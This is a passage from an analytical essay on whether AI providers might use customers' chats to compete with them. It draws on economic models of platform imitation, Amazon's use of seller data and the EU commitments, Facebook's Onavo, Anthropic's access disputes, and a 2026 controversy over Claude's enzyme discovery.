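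Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms rule out training on customers' content by default, which contradicts part of Nadella's account. PPC Land reports that Anthropic makes a similar promise about data shared through the software that connects Claude to HubSpot, a customer-management service, with exceptions such as when customers give feedback or opt in. If the companies keep these promises, they won't train their next models on corrections made in a business account unless the customer agrees. Nadella's description fits consumer terms much better, and those terms apply to the founders' individual subscriptions.

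### Learning from users without competing with them

A provider may want interaction data simply to improve its model. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. The firms compete on price in each period, and one wins all the customers. Its product is worth its basic quality plus an amount that grows with the number of periods it has already won, up to a ceiling.

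Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning within a single user. Google Maps learns across users when it predicts traffic from all drivers' journeys. With this kind of learning, the firm that wins customers in one period gets further ahead and keeps winning them. A smart thermostat learns within one household, so the longer the household has used it, the more the household would lose by switching brands. A chatbot provider can do both, by training on many people's conversations and by storing "memories" about each of them.

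Hagiu and Wright find that when firms learn in only one of these ways, competition selects the firm that is best for society. If firms learn in both ways, customers want to choose whatever they expect others to choose, and the worse product can win because people expect it to. This can happen even if both products are free and nothing formally stops anyone from switching. Forcing the leader to share its data may not help customers, because firms that expect to share will make less generous offers to attract customers.

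In this model, customers care only about the product and its price, and none of them loses when the firm passes on what it learned from them. This fairly describes someone asking for a recipe, but not the founders, whose rivals use the same chatbot. If training on the founders' chats makes the chatbot better at scheduling, most users gain but the founders lose their lead, even though the provider never meant to compete with them.

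### When copying pays, and who gains from it

Deliberate copying raises a different problem, because it can deter the founders from developing their tool. In an example with invented numbers, development costs 40 and has a 50% chance of success. A successful tool is worth 100 to the founders if they have the market to themselves, and 30 if the provider copies it. Without copying, they expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. With certain copying, they expect to lose 25, because 0.5 × 30 − 40 = −25. If the provider copies a success with probability *c*, their expected gain is 10 − 35*c*, so they go ahead only if *c* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

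The provider earns 20 in fees from a successful tool if it doesn't copy the tool, and 50 if it does. Before the founders start work, the provider wants them to believe it won't copy, because otherwise they build nothing and it earns nothing. Economists call this a commitment problem: the founders can't rely on a promise not to copy, because the provider would earn 30 more by breaking it once the tool had succeeded.

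Even a provider that could make a binding promise wouldn't promise never to copy. If it committed to copying just under two in seven successes, the founders would still go ahead, and the provider would expect to earn about 14 from their project, compared with 10 if it never copied.

Copying also affects the repair firms that buy the tool. When the tool succeeds, copying reduces the combined earnings of the founders and the provider from 120 to 80. Some of the missing 40 may be the cost of building the copy, but competition between two similar tools could pass much of the rest to repair firms as lower prices. Repair firms benefit only if the tool exists. Had it cost 12 to develop, the founders would have built it even if they were certain the provider would copy it, because their expected return would still be 15. Copying would then have lowered prices without preventing the invention. At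 a cost of 40, the founders would not build the tool if they were certain it would be copied. Copying therefore harms innovation most where development is expensive or usually fails, because a few successes have to cover the cost of all the attempts.

Madsen and Vellodi's *Insider Imitation* (2022) studies a more general version of this problem, with marketplaces such as Amazon's in mind. In the model, an entrepreneur pays to develop a product without knowing how many people will want it. The platform sees the demand as soon as the product goes on sale and can then pay a fixed cost to launch a copy. It announces in advance which products it will copy and keeps to that policy.

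The platform does best by immediately copying every product whose demand is above some threshold and leaving the others alone. To see why, suppose that copying a product with average demand earns the platform *G*, before the cost *K* of making the copy, and loses the entrepreneur *L*. If a product has *D* times the average demand, the platform gains (*DG* − *K*)/(*DL*) for each unit of profit the entrepreneur loses. This ratio rises with *D* because a copy costs the same to make however well the product sells.

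In Madsen and Vellodi's model, a ban on using sales data can raise or lower innovation. Under a ban, the platform can no longer pick out the best sellers, so it earns less from copying. Each new entrepreneur is then worth less to it, and it has less reason to attract them by holding back from copying. But entrepreneurs who hope for a rare, very large success no longer face certain copying if they achieve one. The ban raises innovation in sufficiently "experimental" categories, where a few runaway successes make up much of the expected demand, and lowers it in "incremental" categories, where most products sell moderately well.

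Madsen and Vellodi show that delaying a platform's access to sales data, which they call a data patent, always produces more innovation than permanently banning access, provided the delay is long enough. Under fairly mild conditions, a short delay also produces more innovation than having no rule.

Several of their assumptions are doubtful for AI providers. In their model, the platform learns about a product only when it goes on sale, but a chatbot's provider could see the founders' method while they were still developing it. They also assume that the platform keeps its word, and suggest that it could make its policy credible by publicly fixing a budget for imitation. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such limit. The results also depend on copying being costly. If *K* were zero, the ratio above would be *G*/*L* for every product, so sales data would not help the platform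 choose which products to copy, and a ban on using it would change nothing. AI tools that make software cheaper to write bring *K* closer to zero.

### How often does a platform's own product harm buyers?

Economists disagree about this. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (2022), Hagiu, Teh and Wright found that banning a platform from selling its own products there can hurt consumers, even if the platform would otherwise imitate sellers and steer buyers toward its own versions. In the cases they consider most realistic, preventing imitation and steering works better than banning the platform from selling.

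Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, goes further and concludes from recent theory that platform entry is rarely harmful. A marketplace already earns commission on independent sellers' sales. If those sellers compete hard with one another, the marketplace gains from replacing their products only when its own versions leave buyers better off. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, likewise find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to push sellers out.

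Rules against steering can have drawbacks. In a model by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a platform banned from favouring its own products raises its commission instead, which can keep out too many sellers. The researchers expect a ban to help when the platform sells few products of its own and to do harm when it sells many.

Lower prices may also come with lower quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models firms that fine-tune a provider's model with their own data and sell the result. Preparing such data is expensive. The makers of CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, for example, spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. If competition lowers the price a firm can charge, the firm has less reason to do this work, and its customers get a cheaper but worse product. The paper considers competition between the provider's customers, but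 a provider that sold a copy of a firm's product could put the same pressure on prices.

### Why a firm might pay to give its data away

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that a firm may be willing to pay an AI company to take its data. In the paper's model, the firm publishes content and competes with an AI platform for an audience. The firm first decides what fraction *y* of its data to share. The platform then decides what further fraction *x* to buy from outside experts. Users go to the firm only when the platform lacks what they want, so the firm keeps (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) of the audience.

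In the paper's worked example, the whole audience is worth 1 to either side, a full set of expert data costs 0.32, and the firm pays the platform 0.1 per unit of data shared. If the firm shares nothing, the platform buys everything from experts and takes the whole audience, so the firm gets 0 and the platform gets 0.68. If the firm shares 68% of its data, the platform already has so much that buying the rest is no longer profitable. The firm then keeps 32% of the audience and pays the platform 0.068, which gives the firm 0.252 and the platform 0.748.

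The firm and the platform both do better when the firm shares its data than when it refuses. But the firm would have had the whole audience, worth 1, if the platform had acquired no data from anyone. A firm that shares willingly may therefore only be limiting its losses, so its consent doesn't show that the arrangement is harmless.

The result depends on the platform being able to buy a good substitute elsewhere. It also assumes that the platform accepts whatever the firm offers and can hold only a limited total amount of data. The founders are in a somewhat stronger position than this firm because nobody else sells their method, although a provider could hire scheduling experts to devise one. But they are in a weaker position in that they can't choose exactly how much to reveal, because they have to explain as much as the chatbot needs to help them.

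### Profiting from dependence instead of ideas

A provider can also harm its customers without copying anything. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells API access to developers and runs an application that competes with theirs. The provider can give the developers slower answers, tighter limits or fewer features than its own application gets. Economists call this foreclosure, which means that a company uses its control of something its rivals need to weaken them in another market.

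Besanson derives the difference between the quality of service that the provider gives itself and the quality it gives its rivals:

gap = [*a* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) − *p* × *r* × *e* / *q*] / *g*

Here *a* is how much an application's quality depends on the model, *m* is the profit margin on the provider's own application, *S* is that application's market share, and *s* is the share of each rival. The API fee is *p*, *r* is the chance that a rival is active, and *e* is how readily rivals leave when service worsens. The quality of service rivals receive is *q*, and *g* reflects how quickly the cost of better service rises. The part before the minus sign is what the provider gains by drawing customers away from its rivals, and the part after it is the fee income it loses when rivals leave. Discrimination pays when the gain exceeds the loss, so it becomes more attractive as the provider's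 own margin rises, and less attractive as API fees rise or rivals find it easier to leave.

The model has only one provider and treats all rivals as identical. Besanson acknowledges that the incentive is weaker where developers can use routing software to send requests to several providers. The paper gives illustrative gaps for particular companies, on a scale from 0 to 1, but these don't follow from the formula. The formula can't give a gap above about 0.08 with the paper's own values for Google (*a* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, *g* = 1 and twenty rivals), yet Besanson reports 0.27. The paper is a better guide to which conditions encourage discrimination than to how much discrimination to expect. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than rival coding tools built on its API.

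In a two-period version, the provider treats developers well while they are deciding what to build on, then worsens the service once leaving has become expensive, stopping just before they would leave. Interaction data would help a provider find that point, because it shows how heavily a customer relies on features that other models lack.

### What restrains providers

A provider that earns fees from its customers has a reason to want them to succeed, but how strong a reason depends on how they pay. A developer whose product sells well sends more requests through the API and pays more. The founders pay a flat subscription however well their tool sells, so Etro's argument about commissions hardly applies to them. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and its API in early 2026, while ChatGPT brought in about 66% of OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore has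 more to lose than OpenAI by driving developers away.

A provider can also exploit customers by charging high fees. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) finds that a monopoly provider typically charges for both access and use, and that if one charge is capped, it takes more through the other. Such a provider may have less need to copy a customer's product, but the customer still loses much of the profit.

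Reputation can restrain a provider even without a contract. In the illustration, copying a success earns an extra 30. Suppose honest dealing earns the provider 10 a period on average, from an even chance of a fee of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, income one period away is worth 90% of the same income today, so all future periods together are worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If users detect copying with probability *d* and then leave for good, the provider loses 90*d* on average by copying. This loss exceeds the extra 30 only if *d* is more than one third.

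That calculation assumes users never blame an honest provider. But a provider could launch a scheduling tool without having seen the founders' method, and users would have trouble telling this from copying. Suppose users have a 10% chance in each period of wrongly suspecting an honest provider and leaving. Keeping their custom is then worth only about 47 to the provider, because it may lose them anyway, and copying adds only *d* − 0.1 to the chance of losing them. To deter copying, 47 × (*d* − 0.1) must be at least 30, so *d* must be at least 73%. Weak evidence therefore makes reputation a weaker deterrent, both because a guilty provider is more likely to escape blame and because a provider gains less from staying honest.

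The threat is stronger if other customers also leave over what happened to the founders, since a large provider could then lose far more than 90. But those customers must first hear about it and believe it. Customers do react quickly to what they can see. In July 2026, HubSpot withdrew new terms on its use of customer data within four days, after customers questioned them, according to PPC Land. Those terms were published, whereas outsiders have no comparable document to read when a product team privately uses a customer's idea.

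Detection deters copying only if users can leave. If only half of them left after detecting it, the provider would lose 45 instead of 90, and detection would have to be at least two-thirds likely to deter it, even with no false suspicion. If fewer than a third left, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. Sofi points out that models behave differently and use different formats, so a firm that changes models may have to test and rebuild its software. Hagiu and Wright's work suggests that a chatbot that has adapted to one user over many months is even harder to give up. But in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they judge that network effects based on data usually lock customers in less than ordinary ones do.

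Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what providers can charge and give dissatisfied customers an alternative. Nolan reports that they account for 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, and that they are catching up with the leading closed models in performance. One gateway's customers may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many developers already consider these models good enough for some of their work. However, a firm that uses one through a hosting company rather than on its own machines still sends its prompts to another company, and has to check that company's terms instead.

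## Have platforms competed with their customers by using customer data?

Suppose the founders' chatbot provider launches a planning tool for repair firms next year. The founders would know that the provider had their conversations, but not whether the people who built the tool had used them. The builders might have hired someone from another software firm, or noticed that repair firms buy a lot of planning software. Critics of large platforms often treat a launch, together with access to a customer's data, as proof that the platform used the data. Amazon is the most useful case for distinguishing a launch, access to data and use of that data, because former employees spoke to journalists and a regulator could demand internal records.

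### The reports about Amazon's own brands

Amazon hosts independent sellers on its website and also sells there itself, partly under its own brands, such as AmazonBasics. In July 2019 one of its lawyers, Nate Sutton, told Congress that Amazon didn't use individual sellers' data directly to compete with them. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had done so. Its article, which Fox Business republished as *Amazon scooped up data from its own sellers to launch competing products*, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees of the division that develops Amazon's brands. Some said that using such data was common and that colleagues discussed it openly in meetings. Managers who weren't allowed to access the data sometimes went "over the fence", as one former employee put it, by asking an analyst to write a report containing it.

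One of the sellers, Fortem, was a firm much like our founders'. It was a four-person company in Brooklyn that sold an organiser for car trunks. In early 2019 an Amazon employee working on new products opened a report with 25 columns of detail about Fortem's sales and expenses. The report covered more than 33,000 sales over 12 months, at about $25 each, and included Fortem's advertising and shipping costs per item and Amazon's profit of nearly $4 on each sale. People who had used such reports said they worked backwards from these figures to check that a manufacturer could supply an Amazon version at a higher margin before they committed to a product. In October 2019 Amazon launched three similar organisers.

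This is strong evidence that an employee obtained Fortem's data, and fairly strong evidence of how the division used such data. It doesn't prove that Amazon would have stayed out of the market without the data. Any rival could have noticed that Fortem's organiser had become the top seller in its category, but it could not have seen Fortem's costs, which would have helped Amazon set its price. The organiser was still a bestseller when the *Journal* published its article.

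Amazon replied that it prohibited staff from using "nonpublic, seller-specific data" to decide which products to launch. According to Fortune (2020), it said it didn't believe the claims were accurate but had opened an internal investigation. According to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Chronology of Amazon's Representations and Contrary Facts*, Amazon told the committee in October 2020 that its investigation had found that a single former employee had looked up the two products named by the *Journal*, and had analysed "only aggregate data" in line with company policy.

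That answer depends on what Amazon means by "aggregate". Amazon counts data as aggregate if a product has at least two sellers. Fortem made 99.95% of the sales in the report, and the *Journal* traced the other independent seller, who sold 17 organisers. Amazon said that even its own clearance account, which resold returned and damaged goods, could count as the second seller. The denial and the newspaper report can therefore both be literally true. AI providers' promises about aggregated data raise the same problem. If two accounts were enough to make a group, a summary of "scheduling software firms" could consist almost entirely of the founders' work.

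Later reports suggested that the problem went beyond one employee. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats cite a *Politico* report that an internal Amazon audit in 2015 found 4,700 employees with unauthorised access to sensitive seller data. They also cite an October 2021 Reuters investigation, based on thousands of internal documents, which found that Amazon's Indian business had exploited individual sellers' data to launch competing products. Reuters described the copying as part of a formal strategy that senior executives knew about. Amazon told the committee that the reports contained misunderstandings and speculation, but refused to hand over its audits or the documents from its own inquiry. The committee's Democrats were critics of Amazon and chose what to put in the chronology, but Amazon's refusal left outsiders unable to check its account.

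### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had opened its own investigation in July 2019. In November 2020 it sent Amazon a formal list of objections, summarised in its press release *Antitrust* (2020). The newspaper reports had focused on employees who broke company rules while developing Amazon's own brands. The Commission was more concerned with Amazon's whole retail business, including its sales of other companies' brands, and with software that worked as Amazon intended.

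The European Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the decision that closed the case, details the objections. By then Amazon had largely automated decisions about what to sell, what to charge and how much to stock. In the Commission's preliminary view, private data about independent sellers flowed directly into the software that made these decisions, including their sales, revenues, refunds and the number of visits to each offer. Amazon's contract with sellers did not limit its commercial use of transaction data. An internal policy restricted employees, but everyone in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system holding information on individual sellers.

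Amazon's software typically combined data from many sellers before using it. The Commission objected anyway, because each seller could see only its own figures while Amazon could see everyone's. A marketplace can therefore gain an advantage over its sellers even if no employee looks at an individual seller's data. Usage analytics could give an AI provider a similar advantage over firms that build on its model, since each firm sees only its own customers' requests and the provider can count requests across all the firms.

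The Commission had less evidence about the effects. In categories such as household appliances and tablets, Amazon typically made between 50% and 90% of the revenue while offering only 2% to 15% of the products. Independent sellers also typically stopped selling a product once Amazon entered. Sellers' data could explain both facts by helping Amazon pick the best products, but so could cheaper delivery or a better position on the page. In a parallel case, the Commission was investigating whether Amazon favoured its own offers in the "Buy Box", the prominent spot from which most customers buy.

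The Commission did not have to settle which explanation was right, because in December 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Amazon, which disagreed with its preliminary conclusions. The Commission notes in its decision that this procedure involves no full assessment of the harm, or of any benefits that might outweigh it. The case revealed a good deal about how Amazon's systems used sellers' data, but it did not end in a ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

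Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, whether through employees or software. The promise covers Amazon's own brands and includes aggregated and anonymised data, so combining one seller's data with a second seller's 17 sales would no longer allow Amazon to use it. According to EUbusiness, the promise lasts five years and an independent trustee monitors it. If Amazon breaks it, the European Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving that it infringed competition law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also accepted commitments on seller data in November 2023, according to its *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*.

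### What happens to sellers when Amazon enters

Economists have studied how Amazon competes with the independent sellers on its site by comparing products that it began to sell with products that it did not. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data on 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon's US website in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or about 3%. It was more likely to start selling a product that sold well, had good reviews and was cheap to ship. The odds that it did so were 25% higher for products rated above four stars than for products without ratings.

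Amazon was less likely to start selling a product itself when third-party sellers had to answer many customer questions about it. Each additional answer per month was associated with about 10% lower odds that Amazon would do so. This is somewhat reassuring for the founders if their customers need a lot of help, because a provider that copied their software would have to give that help too.

To estimate the effect of Amazon's entry, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had started selling with a similar one that it hadn't. Customers benefited because shipping cost $1.84 less on average while prices were about the same. The products also sold considerably better. The original sellers were six percentage points more likely to stop offering the product, although more than 40% of sellers dropped their products even when Amazon stayed out. Sellers that faced Amazon's entry also reduced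 their whole product range by 24.1% relative to other sellers.

Entry in this study meant that Amazon began selling the same item, not that it made a copy. The study can't show whether Amazon used private data. Zhu and Liu think Amazon learned from its sellers, and cite the journalist Brad Stone's interviews with Amazon executives, but they concede that they could not rule out that Amazon chose the products independently. They took the product characteristics in their model from public web pages, so a rival retailer could have collected the same information and chosen the same products.

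A later study of Amazon's German site, *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022), found less harm. It used records of every sale in the Home & Kitchen department from July 2016 to May 2021 to examine products that a single independent merchant had introduced and Amazon later began to sell. Over the 40 weeks after Amazon entered, independent merchants' prices fell slightly and they had the products in stock less often, but their total revenue and the number of merchants did not change measurably. Amazon's own sales were usually 3% to 7% of what the merchants had sold before it entered. Amazon's own brands, which had caused most of the controversy, brought in 0.3% of the department's revenue.

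These results are hard to reconcile with the Commission's preliminary finding that sellers typically leave when Amazon enters, even though both concern Germany in roughly the same years. Part of the difference may arise because Crawford and colleagues excluded cases in which Amazon entered early in a product's life. They did so because demand for a new product may be rising anyway, which could hide the effect of entry. That is a sound statistical reason, but it means the study leaves out the months when an inventor has the most to lose.

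Amazon supplied the data for the German study, paid the researchers for their time and had to approve the paper's release. The researchers say Amazon had no role in the design or analysis. Their data gave them a much fuller view of sales than Zhu and Liu had, but outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The study also doesn't test the *Journal*'s allegation, because the researchers combined data across merchants when they studied how Amazon chose products. They could not have detected a decision based on one merchant's figures.

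Platforms don't always enter their customers' markets. Zhu and Liu discuss earlier field studies of Intel, which generally tried not to compete with companies that built devices around its processors. Those companies had to spend heavily on products designed for Intel's chips, and would have spent less if they had expected Intel to become a rival. Listing an item on Amazon costs a seller little, so Amazon has less need to reassure sellers that it won't compete with them. AI providers are closer to Amazon's position than to Intel's because developers can often move software from one model to another, though this also makes a provider easier to leave.

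### App developers who feared Google and Apple

A platform can change what its customers build before it launches a competing product. In *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) studied how Android app developers responded as the threat of Google's entry into their markets grew. The developers worked less on improving the threatened apps, raised those apps' prices, and shifted their innovation elsewhere. According to a summary of the study, this shift could push developers into less profitable work, but it could also reduce waste if many of them had been building nearly identical apps.

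For the founders, this would mean charging more for the scheduling tool while they still could and putting their effort into something the provider was less likely to build. Their customers would pay more and get fewer improvements, even if the provider never launched a rival.

A platform's entry into a market can also help other developers. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. It estimates that Google's entry made developers of competing photography apps 9.6% more likely to release a major update. A large company's arrival may draw users' attention to the whole category, including rivals' apps.

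The effects seem to depend on the platform and the market. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's new apps benefited other developers and encouraged innovation, but its results for Google's apps on Android were different. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) found that Apple's entry deterred new competitors. (Developers use the term for losing a market to Apple, after Apple's search tool Sherlock, which displaced an independent program.) Leyden studied 23 cases between 2016 and 2021. He grouped apps into markets by the similarity of their descriptions, then compared how the markets changed after Apple entered them at different times. Many markets showed no meaningful response. In others, developers changed their apps' quality and how they charged in opposite directions, and apps similar to Apple's often fared differently from less similar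 ones.

An average across many apps is therefore weak evidence about one small firm with one product. These studies also measure what followed a platform's entry, or the threat of it, not how Google and Apple chose which apps to build.

### Onavo and the customers of rivals

Facebook collected data about rival apps from the phones of people who used them. In 2013 it bought Onavo, an Israeli company whose free app routed a phone's internet traffic through Onavo's servers. Onavo presented the app as a way to protect users, but the app also let Facebook see which other apps they used and how often. In December 2018 a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents, including charts that used Onavo's data to compare the use of Facebook's apps with that of rivals such as WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

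The documents are direct evidence that Facebook used the data to watch competitors. They are weaker evidence that the data led Facebook to buy WhatsApp, since WhatsApp's rapid growth was publicly known. Still, Facebook could have used precise figures on daily use to judge how serious a rival WhatsApp was becoming and how much to pay for it.

WhatsApp could not have prevented this by guarding its own records, because the information came from its users' phones. The founders could be exposed in the same way, even if they had never used a chatbot. If repair firms ask a chatbot how to set up the founders' tool, why it fails on certain days or whether a cheaper one exists, the provider can learn how popular the tool is and where it falls short.

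### AI companies in their customers' markets

AI providers have openly entered markets where they have customers. Dinneen and Vagle note that start-ups are already losing their businesses as OpenAI and others add features to their main products. They expect software, legal and financial firms to be especially exposed, because what these firms type into a model can be close to what they sell. They leave open whether any provider uses this information to compete. The launches described below are evidence that a provider entered a market, and in some cases that it could have seen a customer's information, but they are not evidence that it used that information to enter.

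Coding tools are the clearest example of a provider competing with its customers. Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies such as Cursor, and competes with them through Claude Code. OpenAI also sells models to makers of coding tools and makes its own tool, Codex. GitHub Copilot had shown years earlier that programmers would pay for AI assistance, so neither company needed private data to learn this. Interaction data would be more useful for improving a tool after launch, for example by showing which tasks make programmers give up on a rival's product.

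Two disputes in 2025 showed what else a provider can do to a customer that becomes a rival. In June, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, with only a few days' notice. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Both reasons make commercial sense, but the short notice left Windsurf's users little time to adjust.

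In July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, citing *Wired*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaching a ban on building competing products. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that such testing was "industry standard" and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

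The two companies disagreed about whether the testing was legitimate, but neither denied that it had happened. To enforce a ban like this, a provider has to know something about who its customers are and what they are doing, though PYMNTS does not report how Anthropic found out. In both disputes, Anthropic's advantage came from controlling access to a model that the other company wanted. Neither dispute involved a claim that Anthropic had copied a customer's product.

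In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, days after its product chief had left the board of Figma, which mainly sells design software and had built features on Claude. Directors hear a company's plans in confidence, so the timing led people to ask what Anthropic had known. But what a director learns is separate from what a customer enters in prompts, and different duties protect each. Leaving the board before the launch is also what a director with a conflict of interest should do. The timing is consistent with misuse of either kind of information, and equally consistent with a company entering an obvious market and handling the conflict properly.

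Anthropic was more open about its reasons for entering drug discovery. On 30 June 2026 it introduced Claude Science, a set of research tools, and announced its own drug discovery programme. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the programme would target neglected diseases that traditional drug makers wouldn't pursue. Anthropic said it wanted to gain experience of drug development and earn credibility with the drug makers that buy its tools. If it keeps to those diseases, it will compete with few of its customers. It did not say what it would do with any promising drug.

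Anthropic also had an obvious source of expertise besides its customers. In April it had paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up whose founders had worked at the drug company Genentech. The start-up was building AI tools for choosing drug targets, designing molecules and planning clinical trials. A drug maker that later saw Anthropic working on a similar target would struggle to tell whether the idea came from its own prompts or from these specialists.

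Claude Science limits what Anthropic receives. As Buntz explains, it runs on a laboratory's own computers, so large datasets can stay there, and it sends Claude only the context needed for each step of an analysis. But for a drug maker, that context might include the name of an unpublished target and the reason for choosing it, which could be worth more to a rival than the full dataset. Anthropic also offers the tool on individual Pro and Max plans, whose usual terms lack the promise of confidentiality that business customers get.

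## Can a user show that an idea was taken?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Our founders could be in a similar position if an AI provider launched a product like the one they had described to its model.

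The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents, each a copy of Claude working on a task by itself, spent 21 hours on a DNA database. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. An agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA, beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic named the system ART and compared it to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and which became the basis of a gene-editing tool.

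In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues add that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when such a virus infects a bacterium. Nobody yet knows what they do. A blog post comparing the announcement with the report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), notes that the researchers had not shown that the enzyme is active.

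### What Mestre alleged and what Anthropic denied

Mestre gave his account to *The New York Times*, and The Irish Times also ran the article, as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he first found the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. His team had known about the repeats for more than a year. It regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

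Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

By 8 October, when CNN published Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre was putting more weight on a different explanation, that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul reports that he still called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own. But he did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request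 for comment.

Other biologists mostly discussed whether Anthropic had made a discovery. Lucas Harrington, whose critical post spread widely, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed Anthropic's paper before publication, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". The most useful comment on Mestre's question came from Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, who told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." If so, Anthropic could have learned of the enzymes from a source other than Mestre's chats, or found them independently.

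It is unclear what Anthropic's denial covers. Read literally, the statement that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow training on chats by default. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search, or it may not count conversations as "user transcripts" once it has filtered them and removed the users' identities. It could clarify the denial by naming the model and listing the kinds of user data it excluded from training.

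Mestre's team knew about the repeats by about September 2025, when Anthropic was just introducing that default. Anthropic would therefore have had little chance to train on the team's earliest conversations about the repeats, unless someone reopened them later. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. Whether Anthropic could have trained on them depends largely on when he last worked on them there, which plan he had, and whether he had switched training off.

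### Five explanations and the records that would test them

Anthropic's result could resemble Mestre's for at least five reasons, and more than one may apply. For example, Claude might have learned some of the background from published papers and then noticed the repeats on its own.

| Explanation | Records that would help confirm or exclude it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained Claude on the team's chats | The training data of the model that ran the search; the training settings on the team's accounts | Anthropic; the team can check its own settings |
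| Staff read the chats | Access logs for the accounts; the biology team's notes and messages | Anthropic |
| Claude drew on published work | Earlier papers and databases; a record of what the agents looked up | The public; Anthropic |
| Scientists guided the search | The prompt, the agents' standing instructions and any earlier trial searches | Anthropic |
| Claude found the system independently | A repeat of the search with a model that can't have learned from the chats; dated notes from other laboratories | Anthropic, for its own models; the other laboratories |

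Mestre presumably has dated drafts and analyses that could prove his team found the repeats first, but not that Anthropic used the team's work. As Recul points out, outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of evidence, because the team's research is still unpublished. A court could order Anthropic to hand over some of its records, but only if Mestre brought a claim and it reached that stage.

The scope of the assurance about staff access depends on who belongs to the "molecular biology team". Anthropic says in its announcement that it built "a single team" to do everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory's experiments. That is a sensible way to organise the research, and it doesn't suggest that anyone read Mestre's chats. But the assurance would be weaker if it covered only the laboratory scientists and not colleagues who prepare Claude's training data.

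Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, though not the repeats or the partner gene beside it. Mestre had also published on related enzymes. *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao, Feng Zhang and others, describes a diverse family of reverse transcriptases that seem to help bacteria defend themselves against viruses. A model could have learned from papers like this which enzymes deserve a closer look, so Mestre's public work may have helped Claude even if his private work did not. In that case he might deserve credit, but he would have no grounds for saying that Anthropic had misused his chats.

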